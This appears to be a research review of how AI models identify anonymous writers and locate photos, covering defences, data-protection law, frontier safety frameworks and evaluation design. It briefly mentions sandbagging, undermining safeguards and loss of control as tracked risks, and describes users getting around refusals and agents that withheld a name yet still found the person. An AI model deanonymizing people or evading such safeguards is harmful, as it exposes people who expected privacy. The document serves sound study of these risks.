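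A rate limit protects speech better than it protects PINs. A sensor read 200 times a second can faithfully record vibrations of up to 100 cycles a second. Most of the detail in speech is faster than that, though it still leaves distorted traces that carry some information. Taps move a phone much more slowly, so slower readings can still reveal PINs. The 2016 PIN results came from a browser, which already supplied readings more slowly than apps could get them. A permission request protects PINs better than a rate limit does, but it can't help if the user has a good reason to grant it, as with a step counter.

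Sound is harder to control because any nearby phone can record it. Harrison and colleagues suggested mixing fake keystrokes into the audio of a call, but didn't measure how much this would lower their classifier's accuracy. Effective noise suppression protects calls against Okada and colleagues' method. Neither measure protects against a microphone in the same room, but a password manager protects passwords there by filling them in without any typing. Adding noise also tends to leave some of the signal readable, as happened when chatbot providers padded their encrypted traffic.

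### Photographs with false clues

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called GeoShift, which plants false clues about where a photo was taken. A model picks a distant place that looks similar, then changes a few details to match it. In one photo of a ship in San Diego, the model changed the ship's name, replaced the American flag with an Australian one, changed "California" to "Australia" on a sign and added a faint watermark naming Sydney.

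The researchers tried this on 525 outdoor photos from around the world, with no famous landmarks. The table shows how often two models could locate them:

| Photos | Gemini 3 Flash, within 1 km | Gemini 3 Flash, within 25 km | GPT-5 mini, within 1 km | GPT-5 mini, within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.7% | 58.5% | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Edited | 3.8% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| Edited, best of three guesses | 9.0% | 23.6% | 5.1% | 27.1% |

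The edits prevent most precise guesses, but a determined stalker who asks for three possible places and can check them still gets the right city about a quarter of the time (last row). Part of the increase over a single guess comes from having more guesses.

In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model detected that the clues contradicted one another. In the rest, the view was too distinctive to disguise with small edits. Both models in the test are well behind the best ones now available, which may be better at detecting contradictions. Several photos of the same place would also reveal the edits if each pointed to a different false location, so Shi and colleagues suggest using the same false location for all of them.

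GeoShift also makes the picture untrue. It altered signs in every photo that a model had located precisely and that it then successfully disguised. That may be fine for a holiday snapshot, but it would ruin a photo meant as evidence of a war crime or a car accident.

Other defences alter an image's pixels in ways that people barely notice but that disrupt a model's reading of it. *GeoShield* (2025) introduced this approach for general-purpose models. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on it and reported that five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, placed fewer than 5% of the protected photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Hiding the region or country still required visible edits.

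Shi and colleagues doubt that such changes will keep working, because they are tuned to fool particular models. Wang and colleagues tuned theirs on one openly available model and found that they also worked on the commercial ones, which is some evidence against this worry. But an attacker can save a published photo and try again with a newer model.

### Rewriting text

The usual tools for anonymizing text mask names, addresses and similar identifiers, so they would leave the "space saver" post untouched. OpenAI (2026) released a free model called Privacy Filter that masks eight kinds of identifier, but warns users in the documentation not to treat the result as a guarantee of anonymity.

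*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) protects writers by using a model's ability to infer personal facts from text. One model reads the text and guesses facts such as the writer's age, job and location. A second model rewrites the passages that gave those facts away, and the first model guesses again. The process stops when the first model can't infer anything more or after a fixed number of rounds.

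They tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled facts from the original comments and 66.3% from comments masked by a commercial Microsoft tool. Three rounds of guessing and rewriting instead lowered the figure to 45.3%, and five rounds lowered it to 41.6%. The guesses helped, since leakage was about 10 percentage points higher when GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without them.

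The remaining 41.6% overstates how much the text still reveals, because a model will often guess some facts, such as sex, correctly by chance or from a stereotype. The method was much better at hiding precise facts than vague ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. With the commercial tool, the figures were 24.6% and 59.2%.

Rewriting also kept the text more usable than masking did. In a study with 50 people, participants would have accepted 93% of the rewritten comments as replacements for the originals, compared with 37% of the masked ones. Each round of rewriting cost less than $0.035 per comment with GPT-4. An open model did almost as well, and people can run it themselves, so they don't have to reveal a private text to a company to anonymize it.

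### Anonymizers against web search

An agent with web access doesn't need to know a speaker's age or income to identify them if the text mentions an unusual project that has its own web page. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) therefore used a web-searching model to look for any detail that might identify the speaker. Their system, AURA, masks those details and replaces them with less specific wording, leaving the rest of the text alone.

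The protection was tested on 53 of the interviews Anthropic published, chosen because an agent had already matched them to a person or a small group. This table shows how many interviews the strongest of three attacking models could still match. The last column shows how much useful information survived, measured by how many combinations of facts about the interviewee and their views a model could recover.

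| Protection | Interviews matched | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 of 53 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 18 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 12 of 53 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 of 53 | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 of 53 | 0.0% |

The last method has a mathematical privacy guarantee called differential privacy, but at that setting it removed all the useful information. With less randomness, it kept up to 59.3% of the information, and the attacker matched 10 interviews.

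The gap between 7 and 12 is small for a sample of 53, but the other two attackers also matched fewer interviews with AURA than with the older method. Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of what to hide. When AURA looked only for the eight standard personal facts that Staab and colleagues had used, the attacker that had matched 7 interviews matched between 9 and 14.

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of their fictional interviews, for which the right answers are known. At least one AI system had already identified the person in each interview. Before masking, twelve setups named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. Masking names and similar identifiers reduced this only to 62.0%, and at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

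Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering the average identification rate to 34.2%. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still identified 56.6% of the people. Some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details can also lead an agent to a stranger who happens to fit them, exposing that person instead.

Defences look weaker still when someone has written many texts. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting anonymous chatbot prompts made almost no difference to how many users they could link to older accounts. They counted a user as linked if even one conversation was. If an attacker has an independent chance *p* of linking each of *n* conversations, the chance of linking at least one is

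1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 20 conversations has an independent 10% chance of revealing a private fact, the chance that at least one reveals it is 88%. A defence that halves the chance for each conversation lowers the overall chance only to 64%.

### Disguising a writing style

Anonymizers remove facts, but a model that knows a writer's work may still recognise their style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 who had written them.

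| Kind of text | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews from six volunteers | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Published peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting probably made so little difference for papers because their subject and references identify the authors, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning has to keep those. The large drop for private reviews is encouraging, but it is based on only six people. The researchers also didn't test Fable 5.2, which is better at naming authors than either model in the table.

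Paraphrasing gave the least protection to the writers who were easiest to identify. For writers whose work was very familiar to it, Opus identified who wrote 32 of the 34 original stories and an average of 27.5 of the paraphrased ones. Deleting old posts wouldn't help these writers much either, because models already trained on the posts would still recognise the writers.

### Refusals

AI developers can train a model to refuse requests to identify people, or block such requests before they reach it, but so far they seldom do either. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models tested, but still for under 2% of texts when used through the programming interface for software developers. Fable also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because it saw too little evidence. Counting both these answers and its refusals, Fable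 named nobody for 6.9% of texts.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%), compared with 14 (1%) through the programming interface. So a developer could make refusals much more common without building a new model. But anyone who gets a refusal in Claude Code can try the programming interface instead.

Instructions to protect privacy have similarly uneven effects. When Wen and Li told their agents not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any change to the text produced. Two setups named nobody correctly, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half the people, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly. When agents withheld a name, they had still found the right one 37% of the time, and they often described the person in enough detail for a reader to search for them. These instructions can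 help a company prevent its own assistant from identifying people by accident, but someone who wants a name can leave the instructions out.

A refusal can also be hard to enforce. Wang and colleagues found that refusals to locate photos offered little protection against a determined user.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this approach, because anyone can download and run them on their own machines. The developer can't see the requests, suspend an account or recall the copies. Users can also retrain a model so that it stops refusing. Refusals by the leading companies would do little against agents that search the web, since open-weight models are about as good at that task. They would do more to prevent people from identifying an author from a single text, where open-weight models are further behind.

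Refusals also hurt people with good reasons to ask. A journalist may need to know where a photo of an air strike was taken, and a historian may want to know who wrote an unsigned pamphlet. Some of the best protections would stop working too, because an anonymizer has to infer a writer's secrets before it can hide them, and GeoShift has to find the clues to a location before it can change them. A model usually can't verify whether the person asking wrote the text or took the photo, and the models tested on VLM-GeoPrivacy were poor at judging which locations to withhold.

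### What the law counts as anonymous

Data-protection law instead restricts what organisations may do with information about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It does not cover truly anonymous data, so organisations can publish or sell such data much more freely.

Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them. The regulation's preamble says this assessment should consider the cost and time involved, the technology available and how it is developing. In a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice added that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much effort that the risk of identification is insignificant.

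The UK's regulator recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. They can search the internet, consult public records and ask questions, but they have no specialist skills such as hacking and don't commit crimes.

Under either test, a dataset can stop being anonymous without anyone changing it. A motivated intruder arguably couldn't have designed an algorithm to attack the Netflix ratings, but could give Ko and colleagues' agents instructions in plain English. About a month after Anthropic released interviews with scientists, Li matched some of them to published work for under $2 per match, including the cost of failed attempts. It seems reasonably likely that someone would spend that much.

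Organisations have to judge the risk when they release data, and they can't take back the copies later. The GDPR directs them to consider technological developments but doesn't specify how many years ahead. Testing a dataset with the best current AI agents before release would catch the obvious failures, but it can't show that the data will still be anonymous two years later.

The answer can also depend on who holds the data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on this in *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute between the EU's data-protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the board could match to people.

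The Court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion is information about that person. But it also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people behind it. The board could identify the commenters, so it should have told them at the outset that Deloitte might receive their comments.

Agents make that distinction harder to apply to free text. If one of the comments mentioned the writer's village, former job and the year they bought their shares, a recipient with an agent might identify the writer without seeing the key to the codes. The comments could then be personal data for the recipient as well.

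In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the wider package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient does. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

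The choice of definition matters most when one organisation has something that another lacks, such as the key to a set of codes. It matters less for detailed interviews or posts, because any organisation can now run the same agent for a few dollars.

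## What do frontier evaluations test now?

Data-protection law applies mainly to organisations that hold information about people. A developer's own tests have more influence on whether a model that can infer such information is released to the public. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and describe what they do when a model reaches a threshold. These frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The ability to infer private information comes up mostly in other documents, which seldom specify what must happen after a bad result.

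### How a capability qualifies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on an earlier framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
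- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have achieved the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

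An outcome can count as net new just because AI makes it much cheaper, and lower cost is the main change that agents have brought to deanonymization. The severity test is harder for privacy harms to meet. If being identified cost each victim $10,000, causing $200 billion in damage would require 20 million victims.

OpenAI also has five research categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None of the eight categories is deanonymization, surveillance or private inference. Cybersecurity comes closest, but its thresholds concern attacks on computer systems, and an agent can identify the users of a public forum without attacking one. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering,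 or tricking people into helping an attack. Private facts about the target would make social engineering easier, but the framework doesn't separately measure how well a model can find them.

Persuasion is a useful precedent. OpenAI used to track it, and in 2024 it was the only one of four categories in which GPT-4o scored above "low". OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, saying that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. The company now relies on usage rules and misuse investigations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Two companies with similar frameworks made opposite decisions about closely related capabilities, so the choice of what to track depends heavily on judgement.

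### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in a tracked category needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's top management, which decides.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to reach that threshold. This meant that with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

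OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had already paused internal work that did not meet its new controls and had required staff to run alignment tests before using the model. Even the highest rating therefore slowed OpenAI's work without preventing the release. If private inference had a threshold, a model that crossed it would probably also be released, but with more safeguards.

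OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses models in the same three tracked categories. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both versions of GPT-6.2 are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra is also rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI is also working on separate rules for training, but the early guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concern technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

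### The other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve developers. In the versions it compared, the other four leading companies tracked much the same dangers as OpenAI:

| Developer and version | Main risks with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
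| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |
| Meta, first framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks; loss of control |

None of these versions had a threshold for deanonymization, surveillance or private inference.

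Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their frameworks since. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and sets rules for external review. A risk report can influence a release, but it constrains the company less than a promise to stop at a threshold.

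Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still focuses on "severe risks". The update merged the domains for misalignment and automated AI research and added tracked capability levels, an extra kind of threshold, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

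In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta announced that its new framework covered more types of risk. But Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome. A stalker finding one person's address would fall far below those thresholds, however badly that person suffered.

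### Capability and willingness

In its tracked categories, OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. It uses the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower limit because people may later find better ways to use the model.

Privacy tests usually measure something else. Developers report them in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, and the usual question is whether the model goes along with a request. The two measures are related by

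P(correct name) = P(model answers) × P(answer is correct).

Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests to identify someone and is right half the time when it answers. It will give the correct name in 1% of cases. If a user gets around the refusals, that rises to 50%, assuming the model is equally accurate on the requests it used to refuse. The refusal rate doesn't measure the model's ability to identify people, because a model that couldn't identify anyone could also refuse 98% of requests.

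OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, describes a test in which OpenAI asked the model to identify people in photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of the time and its accuracy was 0%. Because OpenAI had trained it to refuse, this score doesn't show that it couldn't recognise the faces.

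The same card did describe a capability for geolocation. It stated that GPT-4V usually could not locate a photo more precisely than the city, so someone was unlikely to find a person's exact location with the model alone. That reassurance no longer holds, because the best models now place nearly a quarter of outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken.

Privacy concerns also appear to have delayed GPT-4V. OpenAI announced the image feature in March 2023 but did not begin a general release until September. That July, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI was limiting access partly because of fears about face recognition. A developer can hold back a feature over privacy without a formal threshold, but nothing obliges it to do so again.

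OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o reported similar tests on voices. After further training, the model correctly refused 98% of requests to identify a speaker, up from 83%. OpenAI also tested whether the model refused to guess things that a voice can't establish, such as a speaker's religion, and gave cautious answers about things a voice might reveal, such as an accent. The share of appropriate responses rose from 60% to 84%. These results show that training changed how the model responded, but not how many speakers it could have recognised or how often its guesses about them would have been right.

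The GPT-6 Astra card also relies largely on willingness tests for everyday safety. OpenAI gave the model difficult requests based on real conversations and measured the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allowed. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so failure rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The image tests combined pictures with disallowed requests and measured whether the responses were safe. OpenAI could therefore give the model a perfect score without learning how precisely it can work out where a photograph was taken.

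The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for users under 18, agents and images in its chapter on model safety, but none for privacy. OpenAI may still have tested privacy under another heading, since its 2025 card for GPT-5 included requests for personal data as one category in a general safety test.

### Official lists of risks

Researchers recognised private inference as a risk well before these frameworks existed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, lists 21 risks and separates leaking private information from "correctly inferring" it. The paper explains that a model could infer something about a person from patterns in data about other people, even if that person's information was not in its training data. It also lists illegitimate surveillance, which language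 models could make cheaper. Two years later, GPT-4's results on Reddit profiles confirmed the concern about inference.

NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks counts the deanonymization of health, location and other personal data as a data-privacy risk. It also warns that models may correctly infer sensitive facts by combining information from different sources, and that wrong inferences can harm people too. The profile suggests many actions for organisations, but it is voluntary and sets no score at which a developer should delay a release.

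The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, distinguished accidental leaks from deliberate violations of privacy, such as using AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people. It also said that researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI. Lermen and colleagues published their tests of agents more than a year later. They showed that deanonymization had become cheap, but did not measure how often people were doing it.

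Governments have focused mostly on other risks. When the US government reorganised its AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the new body to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Britain's equivalent institute has a similar focus, though it also helped fund research on identifying where photographs were taken.

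California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI does, but it covers only three kinds of incident. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law normally wouldn't cover someone who uses a model to infer private facts and then attacks people himself, even if more than 50 people died.

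The European rules leave more room for privacy. Under the EU's AI Act, serious effects on fundamental rights can count as a systemic risk if they arise from the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells developers how they can comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code mentions privacy and the protection of personal data among the things to consider. If a developer concludes that its model poses a systemic risk to privacy, it must assess that risk and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

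OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with both sets of rules. Its definition of "systemic" risk covers California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic ones, so a threat to privacy could qualify even though the Preparedness Framework doesn't track it. But OpenAI would first have to decide that the threat was systemic, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

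### Not tested or not published

The table brings together how these documents treat private inference and whether a bad test result could delay a release under their rules.

| Document | Treatment of private inference | What its tests measure | Could a bad privacy result delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Not a tracked or research category | Capability, in other areas | Not under its thresholds |
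| Anthropic 2.2, Google DeepMind 3.0, Meta's first framework and xAI's 2025 framework | No threshold | Mainly other dangers | Not under their thresholds |
| GPT-4V card, 2023 | Identifying people; locating photos | Mostly willingness for people, capability for places | No set rule, though the feature came out late |
| GPT-4o card, 2024 | Identifying speakers; guessing traits from voices | Willingness | No set rule |
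| GPT-6 Astra card, 2026 | No privacy entry in the model-safety contents | Willingness, in its general safety tests | No privacy threshold in the framework |
| NIST profile, 2024 | Names deanonymization and inference | No required test | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Privacy is an optional addition to four required risks | Depends on the developer | Yes, if the developer finds a systemic risk |

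A developer may have tested a capability even if it has no threshold, but the result then has no agreed consequence. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the results for tracked categories, with redactions where necessary, but it makes no such promise about other capabilities. A company could measure how well its model identifies strangers and not publish the result.

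Developers also publish some results where few people interested in privacy would look. Anthropic measured how precisely its models can identify where a photograph was taken, but reported the results in a paper on military targeting. Because the test measured capability, its results are more informative about the risk to an ordinary person than any refusal rate in the GPT-4V system card.

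## How could the ability be measured soundly and ethically?

Anthropic could score its photograph test because Flickr had recorded where each picture was taken. Tests of whether a model can identify who wrote a text are harder to score, because the testers must know the writer's identity themselves. If the writer wanted to stay anonymous, identifying them is the harm the testers are worried about.

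Li and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing interviews for comparing anonymizers. They used the 53 in which an existing attack had found a person or a small group. The set works for that comparison, but it can't be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the other 1,197 interviewees a better attack would find. Building the set also meant identifying people who may not have expected to be identified. Li points out that the script for most of the interviews included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

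When the right answers are unknown, Ko and colleagues report only the number of identifications they could confirm, rather than a success rate. This is honest, but the count shows only that identification can succeed, not how often it does. Measuring a success rate requires known answers, which researchers have found several ways to get without identifying anyone who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Where the right answers come from

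One way is to test the model on people who use their real names, with the names hidden. For their Hacker News tests, Lermen and colleagues had a language model remove web addresses, usernames and other direct identifiers but keep employers, interests and demographic details. They wanted the task to be nontrivial for a motivated person. The score depends largely on how much is removed, since the test becomes a simple lookup if too much identifying information remains and impossible if none does. People who use their real names are also unusually open, so recall will probably be higher than it would be for typical users.

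Even here the answer key was incomplete. Lermen and colleagues found four more accounts that apparently belonged to people in the test. If they had missed these accounts, they would have marked some correct matches as wrong.

Testers can avoid using names by splitting one account's history in two. They know that both halves belong to the same account, and they can make thousands of such pairs. Pham and colleagues did something similar with over 175,000 chatbot conversations from more than 25,000 users, whose accounts were already known. But two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues reduced the resemblance by discarding a year of comments around the split, so that the halves couldn't match just because both discussed the same news. In their film test, however, they kept only users who had mentioned at least one film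 in both places, so recall among all film fans would be lower.

Invented people can't be exposed, so Yukhymenko and colleagues could publish all 7,823 comments by their fictional Reddit users. Models scored lower on these profiles than on real ones but ranked in much the same order. Invented profiles therefore seem good for comparing models and less good for estimating the danger to real people. Because the people don't exist, the profiles also can't test whether an agent would find someone on the web.

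Wen and Li got around that by basing their fictional interviews on real people. They tried to make the interviews lifelike. About 48% of the facts they had collected about each person didn't appear at all, and another 22% came up only indirectly. Thirty people who tried to tell the interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

But a text can look real and still be much easier to trace than a real one. The best agents named the right person for nearly half of the fictional interviews, while Wen and Li found matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's real ones. The two figures come from different models and standards of proof, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the gap probably arises because the fictional interviews were built from web pages that the agents could find.

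Volunteers can supply real texts and confirm the answers, but there are few of them, and the result depends heavily on who they are. Six people gave Desai and colleagues their private peer reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers and 23% of those by the other four. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 71% and 14%. A different six volunteers could easily have halved or doubled the average. Whistleblowers and abuse survivors, who have the most to lose, are also the least likely to volunteer.

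Private records with known authors avoid most of these problems. The 15,136 conference reviews in the same study came from people who had expected anonymity, and the conference already knew who wrote each one. A university ethics board approved the work. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, and only he saw the reviews. He sent the AI companies the text of each review without names or other details about the reviewer, and did the scoring locally.

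This is the most convincing design so far, but few organisations hold such records and even fewer should share them, so other researchers can't check the results. The reviewers were also machine-learning researchers, whose work is probably well represented in training data, so we can't assume the same rate for nurses or teenagers.

Measuring the ability requires more than one source of answers. Private records or volunteers give the best estimate for a particular group, while invented profiles are better for a test that developers repeat with every new model. Split histories are the easiest way to get the thousands of cases needed to measure rare errors.

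### Has the model seen the answer?

A model can do well on any of these tests because the answers were in its training data. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit profiles for this and found that the models had memorized only a few common quotes and web addresses. But they checked only for memorized text, and a model that can't recite any of a user's comments could still have learned that the user lives in Leeds.

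Recognising a reviewer from their other papers is the ability the test is meant to measure, so it doesn't count as contamination. Removing every familiar author from the test would leave most of the danger unmeasured.

The safest check is to use texts whose authorship was never public, or texts newer than the model's release, not just its stated training cutoff. But recent texts soon become too old to test newer models. Of the texts Desai and colleagues collected, 28% predated the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all predated the release of Claude Fable 5.2. A developer that wants to test every model on recent texts needs a new collection each time.

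An agent with web search can also find the answer key online, so Wen and Li blocked all results from the Reddit forum where they had found their subjects. They ran four models both with and without search, which gives a rough idea of how much of a model's performance comes from memory and how much from search.

### With a list or without one

A candidate pool makes the experiment easier to control, because testers can change its size, add people who have no match, and see how recall falls as they demand more precision. In their test on split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues searched for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates, then also searched for 5,000 users who weren't in the pool. They developed the method on a separate set of users, which matters because choosing a confidence cutoff after seeing the answers inflates the results.

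Open-world tests are closer to what a stalker with no list of candidates would face. But an agent that searches the web usually produces one set of answers, which gives only one pair of precision and recall figures. The score also depends partly on the search engine, and Lermen and colleagues couldn't separate its contribution from the model's. A later run may give a different score because the web has changed.

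A good evaluation needs both the list test and the open-world test. The list test is better for tracking progress and measuring false alarms, and the open-world test is better for finding out whether the model can name the person. Scores from the two shouldn't be averaged, because a list can raise accuracy a great deal, as it did for the conference reviewers.

### Why accuracy misleads

Both kinds of test need to include people who can't be found, because in practice they will often be the majority. Suppose a system searches for the owners of 10,000 accounts, correctly matches half of those that have a match, and wrongly names someone for 1% of those that don't.

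| | 10% have a match | 1% have a match |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a match | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct matches | 500 | 50 |
| Accounts without a match | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False matches | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 85% | 34% |

The system is equally good in both columns, but in the second column, two out of three people it names are the wrong ones because there are many more chances for a false alarm.

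The example assumes that the system never picks the wrong person for an account that has a match. If it did so 7% of the time, about as often as the Hacker News agent, precision would fall to 76% in the first column and 32% in the second. When fewer accounts have a match, these wrong choices matter less and false alarms about the other accounts matter more.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this. If correct abstentions count as right answers, the system in the second column is right about 98.5% of the accounts, but a useless system that never names anyone would score higher, at about 99%. If testers leave out every account without a match, accuracy no longer reflects the false alarms.

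Precision at a fixed recall is more useful. Testers could measure what share of a model's answers are correct when it has to find, say, half of the people who can be found, so that it can't get a perfect score by answering only one easy case. Lermen and colleagues instead report recall at a fixed precision, which describes the same trade-off. With either measure, testers should also report the share of people who had a match, so that readers can recalculate the result for other settings.

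Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a large test. Suppose 1% of accounts have a match and a system finds half of those matches. To reach 90% precision, it can raise false alarms on at most about one in 1,800 unmatched accounts. If a test with *n* unmatched accounts produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the system meets the limit would therefore take about 5,300 unmatched accounts with no false alarms. If only one account in 10,000 had a match, it would take about 540,000. Few studies of real people could be that large, so claims about searching whole platforms will remain projections for some time.

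### Can it, will it, and does it help?

Even a perfect measure of precision and recall covers only part of the question. Willingness needs its own test, and so does usefulness, since a model may do well by itself and yet add little for someone who already has a search engine and a free afternoon. That makes three tests:

| Test | Setup | What to measure | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model with its best tools and as few refusals as possible | Precision at a fixed recall | Investigators with the same texts, tools and time |
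| Willingness | The model as released, with harmless and harmful requests | How often it identifies someone, and how often it completes legitimate work | Analysts given the same requests |
| Uplift | People randomly assigned to work with or without the model | Right and wrong names, time and cost | The group without the model |

Uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it, but the recent studies of account linking mostly measure what agents do by themselves. Their estimates of the hours an investigator would need are plausible, but a trial could show that agents either help or hinder investigators. Skilled people might reject an agent's wrong guesses and do better than either would alone, or they might trust it too much and do worse.

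A model's final answer can be a poor measure of its willingness to identify people. Under Wen and Li's privacy instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra (at its highest reasoning setting) and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the only two setups that never named the right person. But Gemini's searches still turned up the right person's name for 62% of the interviews, compared with 18% for Terra's. A tester who looked only at the final answers would call the two equally safe, so the test should cover the searches and explanations too.

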